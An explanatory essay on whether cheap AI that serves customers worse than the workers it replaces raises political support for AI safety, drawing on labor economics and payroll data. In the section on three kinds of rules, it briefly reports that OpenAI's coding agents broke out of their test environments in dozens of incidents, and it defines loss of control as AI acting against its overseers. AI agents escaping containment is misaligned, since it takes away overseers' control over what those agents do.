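# How AI that replaces workers badly affects political support for AI safety

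## The claim, its steps and the terms it uses

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs and have an AI "voice bot" do the work, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. The workers' union said call volumes rose, and within weeks the bank reversed the decision. The bank apologized to the staff and admitted that it "should have been more thorough", in a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*.

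The bank backed out, but an employer doesn't have to. If the machine is sufficiently cheaper than the staff, a firm can make more money even though the work gets worse. The staff then lose their jobs, customers get poorer service, and the economy gains little. The question is whether that outcome raises or lowers political support for AI safety, or leaves it unchanged. AI safety is the research and policy aimed at preventing severe harm from AI systems. One such harm is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the people meant to oversee them and those people cannot stop them.

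*Automation and its Discontents* (Sterri and Skjelbred, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the hopeful answer, that job loss will build support for AI safety. It responds to a proposal by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that safety advocates should use AI accidents as warning shots to win a ban on dangerous research. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that accidents are unpredictable, that companies can pass them off as fixable glitches, and that a truly dangerous system might behave well until it was too late to act. They argue that job loss is harder to explain away. They expect fast, widespread replacement of workers to mobilize labor movements across borders, and they expect those movements to demand that governments freeze AI before it can threaten more jobs. As a by-product, the freeze would protect against an existential catastrophe.

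That argument requires AI to replace workers quickly, but not to do their jobs badly. If AI does the work badly, the small gains leave fewer people with a reason to defend the technology, but they also give employers less reason to hurry. Sterri and Skjelbred expect mobilization to fail when displacement is slow, because new jobs have time to appear, elites can quiet dissent with small concessions, and isolated workers come to blame their job loss on their own failure to retrain.

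### Frontier capability and deployed quality

Sub-human AI here means a deployed system that does the tasks it takes over worse than the workers it replaces, whatever the best models can do. The comparison is with particular workers on particular tasks, so the same model can be sub-human on a bank's phone lines and better than the staff at sorting the bank's email. It also depends on how performance is measured, since a chatbot can beat the staff on average response time and still fail the customers who most need help. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *Customer service chatbots* (2026), credited chatbots with handling large volumes of routine questions quickly, cheaply and around the clock. But it also described "chatbot purgatory", the loop of automated replies that traps people, and noted that this does most harm when the matter is a disputed debt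 or a medical problem.

The term may look odd in late 2026, when the strongest models exceed human experts at some tasks. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) noted that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, although the best systems could outperform people at some hard problems. But the models' capabilities are uneven, even when OpenAI uses them itself. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18 with the subtitle "The jagged frontier", estimates how often the company's coding agents (programs that carry out multi-step software work) finish research tasks without human help.

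EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied more by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise is not a reliable measure of improved ability. The rates also don't measure how agents compare with engineers, who sometimes fail too.

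OpenAI's researchers still value these agents highly. In answer to a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep them. A tool that usually fails at some kinds of work without help can be very valuable to experts who catch its failures. A customer who calls to dispute a charge has no such expert to help, because the firm saved money by removing that person. This probably explains much of the gap between what the best models can do and how well deployed systems work. The rest may arise because firms pay for older, cheaper models or don't let the chatbot issue refunds.

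### So-so automation

Economists use the term "so-so automation" for automation that is just cheap enough for firms to adopt, so that it displaces workers but adds little productivity. The idea is part of a framework set out in *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), which is based on three effects that a new machine can have on the demand for labor.

Suppose a retailer replaces a call center of 200 people with a chatbot. Economists call the fall in demand for labor when machines take over workers' tasks the displacement effect. If the chatbot saves a lot of money, the retailer can lower its prices and sell more, so it needs more drivers and warehouse staff, and its customers have money left to spend elsewhere. The resulting rise in demand for labor is the productivity effect. The change may also create new work, such as auditing the chatbot's answers, and the rise in demand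 for labor from this new work is the reinstatement effect.

Workers as a group gain or lose depending on the sum of the displacement, productivity and reinstatement effects. *Rebalancing AI* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2023) gives early twentieth-century car manufacturing as an example of a good outcome. Employment grew despite extensive automation, because the industry's expansion stimulated growth in oil, steel and chemicals, and because assembly lines created new design, clerical and machine-operating jobs. So-so automation has the full displacement effect but hardly any productivity effect to offset it. The usual example is the self-checkout kiosk, where shoppers do the cashier's scanning for free. *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it* (Brown), an article for MIT's business school that draws on Acemoglu's remarks, adds automated telephone service. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute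 the slower job growth of the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

The political claim is about systems that are both so-so automation and sub-human AI, but a system can be one without the other. A chatbot that does the job somewhat worse than the staff is sub-human, but if it costs almost nothing, the savings might be large enough that it isn't so-so automation. A kiosk that matches a cashier exactly and costs one percent less is so-so automation but not sub-human.

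### Three kinds of rules

People who tell a pollster they want more regulation of AI may have very different laws in mind. Frontier safety rules aim to prevent severe harm from the most capable models, through testing, incident reporting or the power to block a release. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules of this sort alongside a voluntary slowdown. Worker-protection rules govern how employers use AI, through notice of layoffs, human review of decisions or limits on replacement. Building limits are moratoria and other restrictions on data centers.

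These rules apply to different people. Even the strictest testing rules for frontier models would not stop a bank from replacing its call center with a chatbot, since the chatbot can be much less capable than a frontier model. A county's moratorium on data centers would not stop the bank either, because the chatbot can run from somewhere else. A law requiring notice of AI layoffs would not limit which models a developer can train.

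California's Right to Human Customer Service Act shows how much the three can differ. Chatbots save companies money and "everybody hates them", the California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in *Customer service chatbots* (2026), its analysis of the bill. District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union, sponsored the bill, according to *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026), from Zbur's office. The governor approved it on September 28, 2026, according to the text in GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026). From January 2027, companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue must put a customer through to a person within 15 minutes or schedule the conversation within one business day. Zbur called it probably his most popular bill of the cycle and said that people of any party had complaints to share, in remarks that Slashdot's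 *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) carried from the news site Ars Technica. So cheap, bad AI did lead to a popular demand backed by a union, and then to a statute. The statute is formally a consumer law and does nothing about frontier models. It does require firms to keep some people on the phones, which is presumably part of why a union wanted it.

Support for frontier safety rules can also rise for reasons unrelated to jobs. EconoTimes reported that California took OpenAI to court in November 2026 because the company's agents had broken out of their test environments, in 80 or more incidents by the state's count. If layoffs and support for frontier rules rise in the same year, researchers have to rule out causes like this one before attributing the increase in support to the layoffs.

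Anger about AI may also turn to the nearest targets. Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence quoted by Futurism, expects it to move from well-guarded executives to power substations and the local officials who approved a data center. That would favor limits on building data centers. The people who care most about frontier safety also don't always reach out to displaced workers. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the blogger jesswhittles suspects that many people who worry about extreme risks don't see job loss as their subject.

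The claim holds only if anger about one harm from AI raises support for rules about another, an effect called spillover.

### The five steps

The claim breaks into five steps, and each could be wrong while the others are right.

1. Employers adopt AI that is worse than the workers it replaces. Acemoglu offered Brown four reasons why they might: they can push costs onto customers, they do not bear the social cost of the layoffs, hype leads them to overrate the technology, and some accept poor results now in order to gather data. Exposure is not adoption, though. The model in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) has a firm assign each task to a person or a machine by cost and risk, and a task that AI could do may stay with the person. Gibson (2026), in *AI's effect on customer service headcount*, reported a survey of 275 service leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which only 21%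 had cut human agents because of AI, by 16.7% on average. If the rest cut nobody, that is about 3.5% per firm across the sample. The step is false if firms mostly keep their staff, or if the systems that replace workers do the job as well as they did.

2. The gains are too thin to create many winners or to compensate the losers. This may be true only for a while, since Acemoglu himself expected self-checkout to become efficient within 10 or 15 years. Large gains that reached most people as lower prices, new jobs or payments to displaced workers would refute it.

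3. The public blames AI. Researchers call this attribution: what people take to be the cause of a job loss, whether AI, trade, immigration, the employer or themselves. AI executives who once advertised the coming job losses have begun to play them down, as Futurism notes, which could make AI a less obvious culprit. And people can hate a chatbot and still hold the company responsible. The writer and activist Cory Doctorow does: Doctorow (2026), in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, treats the switch to AI as a sign that the company does not care whether the task gets done well. The step fails if most people who lose work, or who watch others lose it, name some cause other than AI.

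4. The blame becomes a demand for rules on AI. It could as easily become a demand for cash support, retraining, tariffs or a different government. Evidence that people who blame AI want AI rules no more than people who blame something else would sink this step.

5. Somebody organizes the demand, and it reaches frontier safety rules. Here salience matters, meaning how much an issue weighs in people's votes, as distinct from what they say when a pollster asks. So does preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, because it can wipe out what a movement has won in the states. The step is false if organized pressure ends in worker-protection rules and building limits while support for frontier safety rules stays where it was.

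The whole chain is less likely to hold than any one of its steps. If each step had a four-in-five chance of holding given the ones before it, the chain would have about a one-in-three chance. But there is at least one shortcut. Sterri and Skjelbred think that a well-founded expectation of mass automation could mobilize workers before the automation arrives, so the political steps could still happen even if the first two steps failed.

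AI that replaces workers badly could also lower support for frontier safety rules, even as it raises support for a right to speak to a human. Someone whose main experience of AI is a bot that cannot change a delivery address has some reason to find talk of losing control of AI far-fetched. To detect this effect, a survey would have to ask how capable people think AI is and whether bad encounters with it lower that estimate, not only whether they are angry about it.

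## What economic models say about AI that barely beats the cost of a worker

The first two steps of the claim are that employers adopt AI that does the work worse, and that the gains are too small to create many winners. Economists have models in which both happen. Under other assumptions, the same models show large gains, or no loss to workers as a group.

### Tasks and the adoption threshold

Most of the recent work starts from the task model. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2019 version, producing anything takes a range of tasks. A shirt needs design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales, and the firm gives each task to people or machines. The model ranks the tasks by how large an advantage people have in them. Machines do everything below a certain point in the ranking and people do everything above it. Automation raises that point, and the invention of new tasks adds work at the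 human end. Older models assumed that technology makes workers or machines better at everything they do. In the task model, machines take over particular tasks from people, so output can rise while workers' share of it falls.

A firm gives a task to a machine when that makes each unit of work cheaper. Suppose a call-center worker costs an employer $30 an hour and settles six calls an hour, or $5 a call. The firm would adopt a chatbot that settles calls for $4.90 each. In general, the wage divided by the worker's productivity at the task must exceed the cost of the machine divided by the machine's productivity (Restrepo 2023, *Automation*). The saving is roughly the percentage gap between these two costs, which is 2% here.

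Poor work counts as low productivity in this condition. If the chatbot needs two attempts to resolve a problem that a human agent resolves in one, each attempt has to cost less than $2.50. But that holds only if the firm pays for the failed attempt. When a customer gives up, or spends an evening on a problem that an agent would have fixed, the loss doesn't appear in the firm's accounts. Restrepo's basic model treats machine and worker as perfect substitutes at a given task. He says this may be wrong for customer contact, because some people prefer to deal with a human.

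If human agents cost a firm $5 a call, the firm keeps all of them when a chatbot costs $5.01 a call. When the chatbot's price falls to $4.99, the firm replaces them all and saves one cent a call. The full displacement effect arrives at once, but the productivity effect is proportional to the saving, so it starts at zero. This is why Acemoglu and Restrepo think so-so technologies threaten jobs and wages more than brilliant ones do.

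The same machine also saves more where wages are high and workers are scarce. A chatbot that costs barely less than call center workers in Manila could save a lot of money in Zurich. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that these larger savings might explain why automation seems to have been better for workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is aging rapidly, than in the United States.

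In the simplest version of the model, labor's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do. If that share is 60% and machines take over one percentage point of tasks, workers' total pay falls by about 1.7% unless output grows enough to make up the difference. Output grows by 1% times the natural logarithm of the ratio of human cost to machine cost. Workers as a group therefore break even only if machines do a dollar's worth of human work for about 19 cents, although the calculation holds the amount of capital fixed and leaves out new tasks.

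New tasks have offset much of the labor demand lost to displacement in the past. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement reduced US labor demand by 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017 the loss from displacement grew to 0.70% a year and the gain from new tasks fell to 0.35%. They infer these numbers from changes in each industry's labor share, assuming competitive markets. If employers' growing market power also pushed the labor share down, their method would count some of that as displacement.

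### How much the economy gains

The savings on individual tasks add up in a simple way. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of a result called Hulten's theorem:

*gain in productivity ≈ share of total costs spent on the automated tasks × average saving on those tasks*

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. If the automated tasks make up 5% of costs and the average saving is 11%, productivity rises by 0.55%. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would also raise productivity by about 0.55% over a whole decade, or roughly 0.05% a year. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, Lichtenberg (June 2026) reported that Acemoglu still stood by this estimate.

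*AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one based on data from the AI company Anthropic. The two use nearly the same figures for how much of the economy AI can affect and for labor's share of income. Their results differ because they use different figures for how much time AI saves on each task. Acemoglu took his from controlled experiments. Any experiment available in 2024 tested models much weaker than those of late 2026, so his figure is probably too low by now.

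Another objection is that the formula leaves out the largest possible gains. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu dismisses AI's effect on research and development in one sentence, though it could double the rate of productivity growth. The objection is stronger now that OpenAI gives so much of its own research work to agents. The 0.55% figure looks too low as a forecast for AI in general, but it's a better guide to what would happen if most deployed AI stayed so-so.

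The formula also doesn't show how many people lose work. Automating 1% of tasks at a saving of 50% adds 0.5% to productivity. Automating 10% of tasks at a saving of 5% adds the same amount but displaces people from ten times as much work. An economy with a lot of so-so automation can therefore have many layoffs even while productivity grows slowly.

### A call center with 100 agents

A hypothetical firm employs 100 call agents at $50,000 a year each, or $5.0 million in all. Each agent could earn $40,000 in another job. A vendor offers a system that handles all the calls, and the table shows the yearly results at two possible prices.

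| | System costs $4.75m | System costs $1.5m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm | +$0.25m | +$3.5m |
| Agents | −$1.0m | −$1.0m |
| Total if service stays as good | −$0.75m | +$2.5m |
| Customers, if service gets worse | −$0.5m | −$0.5m |
| Total if service gets worse | −$1.25m | +$2.0m |

The firm buys the system at either price. At $4.75 million, giving the agents its entire saving would cover only a quarter of their losses, or $2,500 each. At $1.5 million, it could cover the agents' whole loss, compensate the customers and still keep $2.0 million, but nothing in the example requires it to compensate anyone.

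At the higher price, the firm profits but the economy as a whole loses. The firm spends $4.75 million on computing, software and engineering to free up people whose work elsewhere is worth $4.0 million. A sensible manager would buy the AI at any price below $5.0 million because the firm gains, but the economy gains only below $4.0 million, or below $3.5 million if service gets worse by the amount in the table.

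The example assumes that the agents find new jobs at once, that $40,000 is what their work there is worth, and that the system's price reflects real costs. But software is cheap to copy, so some of the price may be profit. If $1.0 million of the $4.75 million is the vendor's profit, the total loss of $0.75 million (with equally good service) becomes a gain of $0.25 million. The agents are no better off, but the vendor has a strong reason to defend the system.

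The firm ignores the customers' loss only if they don't leave. They might stay because every competitor has installed the same system, or because few people check the phone service before they choose a bank. If enough of them left to cost the firm $0.25 million in profit, the $4.75 million system would no longer save money. Commonwealth Bank seems to have borne some of the loss itself, since the union said that calls increased after the cuts, but at a self-checkout the customers bear it.

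Prices also change. If the system's cost fell by a third each year, it would drop from $4.75 million to under $1.5 million in three years. A firm that buys a system as soon as it costs less than the workers it replaces will nearly always start with a so-so one, because the savings are still small at that point. How long the system stays so-so depends on how fast it improves, and for AI the period could be quite short.

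### When workers as a group lose nothing

Economists have a serious argument that technology rarely hurts workers on average. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) shows that better technology raises the average real wage if doubling all inputs doubles output, markets are perfectly competitive, the interest rate stays constant, and investment goods such as machines don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data suggest that investment goods have been getting relatively cheaper.

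In these models, if machines earn more than the going interest rate, investors build more of them until the extra return disappears. Competition also stops firms from keeping the saving as profit. The gain therefore goes to labor, the only input whose supply can't expand. If all labor is of one kind, or if people can move freely between occupations, every worker gains.

That overturns the 19-cent calculation, which held capital fixed. If firms can add machines at a constant price, even a 2% saving raises pay in the simple model, but only slightly. Automating one percentage point of tasks at that saving would lift wages by about 0.03%. So on this argument, so-so automation doesn't make workers in general poorer, but their gain is too small to notice.

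Caselli and Manning describe where their result can fail. The gains could go to some other scarce input, such as a rare earth needed for robots, instead of to labor. (For AI the obvious candidates are advanced chips and electric power.) Technology could also weaken competition and let firms raise their markups. The analysis compares economies that have finished adjusting, so it leaves out the years in between. And if machines could do everything that people do, labor would no longer be the scarce input, a case that Caselli and Manning acknowledge their analysis isn't suited to.

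Their theorem also doesn't cover worse service. It assumes that new technology never makes the same product more expensive to produce. A chatbot that costs less because it does less for the customer produces a different product, and a price index that misses the difference will overstate real wages.

Even under Caselli and Manning's assumptions, average wages can rise while many people lose. They prove only that at least one type of worker must gain, and in the published version (Caselli and Manning 2019) they more cautiously call a fall in all workers' wages unlikely. Governments could tax the winners and pay the losers without taxing robots, but Caselli and Manning concede that this may be politically difficult, especially if the winners and losers live in different countries, as they might when an American system replaces a call center in the Philippines.

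So something more specific must explain the agents' loss. One cause is that they can't easily switch to other work. Restrepo shows that when productivity gains are modest, real wages can fall for displaced workers who cannot move to other tasks. Former agents crowd into the few jobs open to them and push down pay there, though total output may still rise. The other causes, lost wage premiums and slow adjustment, can make the automation wasteful.

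### Lost wage premiums

In the example, the agents earn $10,000 more than they could elsewhere, a premium economists call a rent. An employer may pay a rent to keep workers motivated, because a union bargained for it, or because licensing rules limit who can do the job. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) adds rents to the task model. A firm compares the cost of the machine with the wage it pays, but the cost to the economy of keeping a worker in the job is what that worker could produce elsewhere. Firms therefore automate some tasks that would cost the economy less to leave with people, and they have the strongest incentive to automate the jobs with the largest rents.

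Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate how much this mattered in the United States from 1980 to 2016. They measure premiums using evidence such as pay differences between similar workers in different industries, the pay that people lose after a layoff, and quit rates (people seldom leave a job that overpays them). On average, the jobs lost to automation paid about 35% more than the workers' alternatives. At that rate, our agents could earn only about $37,000 elsewhere, and their combined loss would be $1.3 million. Automation's cost savings raised total factor productivity by 3%, but the loss of high-premium jobs offset 60 to 90% of that, leaving a gain of 0.3% to 1.3%.

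This is the best evidence that automation can be profitable for firms and nearly worthless for the economy, although it concerns industrial robots and office software rather than AI. Dizikes (2026), in *Study*, quotes Acemoglu as saying, "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity." The size of the estimate depends on whether the researchers have correctly separated premiums from pay for skill or for unpleasant work. They control for unpleasant work and define premiums to exclude pay for skill, but nobody observes a premium directly. It is harder to explain away the finding that, within the groups of workers exposed to automation, wages fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles. The theory predicts the largest losses there because that is where the premium jobs were.

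Acemoglu and Restrepo also assume that premiums are fixed. In the call center, the agents could keep their jobs when faced with the $4.75 million system by accepting slightly less than $47,500 each, losing a little over $2,500 instead of $10,000. To compete with the $1.5 million system, they would have to accept less than $15,000, which few would do. So-so automation leaves room for a bargain over wages, and the waste would disappear if workers and firms always bargained efficiently over both pay and jobs. Managers can also credibly threaten to install a so-so machine, which can lower wages even if the firm never installs it.

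### Slow adjustment

Even without a premium, displaced workers usually need time to find other work. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) models an economy in which workers change jobs slowly and can borrow only a limited amount against future pay. Suppose our agents each need six months to find the $40,000 job. In the first year each earns $20,000, down from $50,000, so their combined loss is $3.0 million instead of $1.0 million. Workers with savings can spread their losses over many years, but those without have to cut spending straight away.

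Beraja and Zorzi argue that firms automate too quickly because they ignore a cost to displaced workers, whose income falls early in the transition, just when they run out of ways to borrow. A government therefore has reason to slow automation even if it doesn't care about reducing inequality. In the quantitative version of the model, the best policy raises welfare by 4%, and slowing automation still brings important gains even with generous social insurance.

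Beraja and Zorzi's result depends on the assumption that the government can tax automation but lacks enough redistributive tools to overcome the limits on workers' borrowing. A government that could lend displaced workers what they needed would have much less reason to slow automation. Their argument applies to the transition rather than the final outcome, since the economy ends up richer once workers have moved.

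In political terms, this is an argument for slower deployment of AI in workplaces, and it applies even when the gains are large. But delay costs a firm less when the gains are small. Postponing the $4.75 million system for a year costs the firm $0.25 million, while postponing the $1.5 million system costs it $3.5 million. A call for delay should therefore meet much less resistance when the technology is so-so.

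### Junior jobs

Automation can also hurt people who never held the job. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models careers in which people have to do junior tasks before they can do senior ones. ("Immiserizing" means making poorer.) Working life has two periods, and people choose either one of these careers or work that needs no experience and pays the same at any age. Then a machine appears that can do the junior tasks.

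Suppose juniors earn $30,000 and seniors $60,000, and the machine does the junior work 10% more cheaply. Junior pay falls to $27,000, because no firm will pay a junior more than the machine costs. Seniors now work with cheaper help, and competition between firms raises their pay to about $63,200. (These amounts come from the paper's wage equations, with its illustrative values scaled to dollars.) Total pay over the two periods barely changes, but more of it comes late. At an interest rate of 25% between the periods, the career's value to someone starting out falls from $78,000 to about $77,600. Fewer people choose it, and a generation later the economy has fewer experienced workers.

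Long-run output falls as a result. The people who switch to other work produce less over their lives, because they had accepted a late payoff only for the career's higher total pay. Asriyan and colleagues prove that long-run output always falls just past the adoption threshold. If the machine is cheap enough, the direct savings outweigh the loss of experience and output rises. In the competitive task model, by contrast, even so-so automation increases output a little.

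Workers who are already senior when the AI arrives do best, because they get the higher senior wage without having lived on the lower junior one. Output rises at first and drops only when these experienced workers retire. Later generations of workers in these careers are worse off, and possibly everyone in those generations is. Because today's seniors gain, Asriyan and colleagues conclude that no policy can prevent the decline without making somebody worse off.

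The result still holds when the model includes longer careers, other preferences and limits on borrowing, but it depends on the machine taking mostly junior work. When the machine takes senior tasks instead, people are paid earlier in life, more of them enter the career, and output rises. This matters for AI because agents can now handle tasks of several hours and may take on senior work too. The model also assumes that junior work is the only way to gain experience, so a good training program, or an AI tutor that taught the same skills, would weaken the effect.

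Asriyan and colleagues test their model on robots in the United States. Industries where robots took over mainly junior tasks lost more employment, and their workforces grew older. For realistic savings, total output still rose, but so many people left the labor force that the gain in GDP almost disappeared. The evidence fits the mechanism, but it doesn't show that AI is having the same effect on junior office workers.

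In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the harm comes first and is easy to see, as laid-off workers run out of money. But in the model of junior jobs, the benefits come first, and the main losers are young people who never get a start or choose a different career. Nobody lays them off, so they have no obvious event to blame on AI.

### From thin gains to political support

None of these models includes voters, so the political claim requires an inference. Suppose the firm that owns the call center has 500,000 customers and passes all its savings on to them. With the $4.75 million system, each customer saves 50 cents a year but gets service worth $1 less, while each agent loses $10,000. The agents have a strong reason to organize, and almost nobody has a reason to defend the system. With the $1.5 million system, each customer saves $7 and still gets service worth $1 less. That gain is still too small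 for customers to campaign for, but if the firm keeps the $3.5 million instead, its owners will pay lobbyists to protect it.

Small gains also change what the agents can reasonably ask for. A $0.25 million saving can't fund severance pay or retraining on the scale of the loss, so the agents do best to ask the firm not to install the system, or to accept a small wage cut instead. A $3.5 million saving leaves room for a settlement. So-so automation should therefore produce more demands for limits, and highly productive automation more demands for a share of the proceeds.

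The opposing argument is that highly productive AI could produce far more anger than so-so AI because it reaches far more workplaces. At $4.75 million, the system is worth buying only for a call center that pays each agent more than $47,500. At $1.5 million, it's worth buying for any call center that pays each agent more than $15,000, so many more agents lose their jobs.

But it would also produce winners who defend it. The mechanization of American farming is the classic case. From about 1850 to 1870, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo, labor's share of agricultural income fell from 33% to 17%. Demand for labor in the whole economy still grew, because expanding industry needed workers, including some to make farm equipment. Defenders of AI may also have misleading figures to cite. Restrepo notes that firms that automate tend to add staff relative to their competitors, but that this isn't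 evidence about employment in the economy as a whole. A company can truthfully report that it adopted AI and hired more people while its rivals shrink.

The distribution of the gains matters as much as their size. If most people benefit through lower prices and new jobs, many voters have a mild reason to oppose restrictions on AI. If the gains go to the owners of chips, data centers and models, the opponents of restrictions are few but rich. Theory can't settle whether large gains would calm the public faster than large layoffs would anger it. Voters' reactions to earlier waves of automation are a better guide.

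Frontier safety rules would not help the agents, because the $4.75 million system already exists. Workers whom today's systems can't yet replace at a profit have the clearest economic reason to want a limit on training more capable models, but they would have to act before they lost anything.

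## What deployed AI has done to jobs, service quality and productivity

To tell which of these models fits the present, economists need to know how much work AI has taken over from people and how much employers save on each task. They have plenty of employment data but struggle to link the changes to AI. They have very little data on the savings, and the closest substitute is what a few companies have said publicly after replacing staff with AI.

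### Companies that replaced people

The Commonwealth Bank expected its voice bot to cut calls to staff by 2,000 a week (The Market Online, *‘Not redundant’*, 2025). According to the union, calls to staff rose, and managers offered overtime and had team leaders answer phones. The bank had maintained that the bot reduced calls, which the union called "an outright lie" (TechRadar, *Now that's an embarassing U-turn*). The bank eventually let the 45 workers whose jobs it had planned to cut choose between keeping their jobs, moving elsewhere in the bank and leaving as planned.

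The bank paid for the overtime, and callers presumably waited longer. Members working in the call center told the union that call volumes were rising, and the union pressed the point for weeks. Many call centers have no union to do that. The cut was also small, affecting fewer than 2% of the bank's contact center staff, which Information Age put at 2,400.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is probably the best-known company to have partly reversed a shift from workers to AI. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, and would add about $40 million to that year's profit. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again, but it rehired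 only some of its staff, and the chatbot still handled most of the chats.

Klarna's own figures imply a saving of about $57,000 for each agent replaced, though the company was preparing to go public and had a reason to overstate the saving. If the figure is even roughly right, the chatbot was sub-human AI but not so-so automation, because it did the job worse than the agents, by the chief executive's account, and cost far less. Customers got worse service for more than a year before the company changed course.

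Information Age also lists IBM as a company that rehired staff after replacing much of its human resources division with AI. But IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, described a successful replacement to The Wall Street Journal in May 2025. He said that AI agents had taken over the work of a couple of hundred HR employees, and that IBM's total headcount had grown because it could spend more on programmers and salespeople.

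HR was a favorable place for IBM to try the bot. Many of the questions are routine, and they come from IBM's own employees, so IBM pays for any working time the bot wastes.

These stories are a poor sample of what happens when firms replace people. Journalists probably over-report reversals, because a company admitting a mistake is more newsworthy than one whose chatbot works. The IBM example suggests that they also sometimes report reversals that didn't happen. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* presents the Commonwealth Bank as one of many firms scrapping plans for automated support. That may be true, but headlines can't establish how many firms have done so.

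Lists of reversals are also biased in the other direction, because they miss some failed replacements. A firm can undo a replacement quietly, by hiring contractors or refilling the jobs under new titles. More importantly, firms tend to reverse course when the failure loses them money. If the failure harms only customers, the firm has no financial reason to reverse, and its managers record a success. The lists therefore leave out the cases that matter most to the political claim, in which a system serves customers worse but is still profitable. The Gartner survey described earlier is a better guide to scale. In it, only about one service leader in five had cut agents because of AI.

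### Fewer young hires, and few layoffs

The most detailed employment evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The three Stanford researchers follow the same US firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and compare employment in the groups by age.

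Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no such gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups.

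Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job loss. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers, not because they pushed them out. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations, and at least as much in the exposed ones.

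The decline also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on how people use its model Claude, and classifies each use as automating a task or helping a person do it. Among occupations that are otherwise similar in their use of Claude, one standard deviation more automation is associated with about 10 points lower employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds. The effect shrinks steadily with age. More use of Claude to help people is associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. This is the study's best evidence that AI itself is responsible, because a general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously affect occupations differently depending on whether AI automates tasks or helps people.

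The same payroll data show that employment of older customer service representatives has held steady or grown while employment of the youngest has fallen, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. SIEPR also reports that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 19% figure measures AI's effect, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues give most of them. They call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured what AI caused. The largest problem is that exposed occupations employ more graduates, who may be having a bad few years for other reasons. In one version of the comparison, employment of young workers grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When the researchers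 compare only occupations with a similar share of graduates, the gap falls to 9 points. When they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points, which is not statistically significant.

That adjustment may remove too much. If AI is good at exactly the work that graduates do, controlling for education hides part of its effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also see a similar gap in jobs that don't need a degree, which is hard to explain by a slump in graduate hiring. But exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. My modest reading of "canaries" is that AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some American occupations, by somewhere between very little and 19%.

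The French evidence on hiring is similar. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, combines administrative records of hires and departures with the central bank's survey of how firms use AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that by March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 were 28% below their November 2022 level in the most exposed occupations, which include translators, journalists and word-processing operators, and 7.5% below it in the least exposed. The fall in the exposed occupations comes to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year.

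But departures fell as well, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. When hiring and departures fall by similar amounts, the number of people in work hardly changes. Bergeaud and colleagues find that total employment doesn't differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. That comparison is limited evidence on its own because, as Restrepo notes, a firm that automates may gain staff at the expense of rivals. The French records do show that the job market has become harder to enter.

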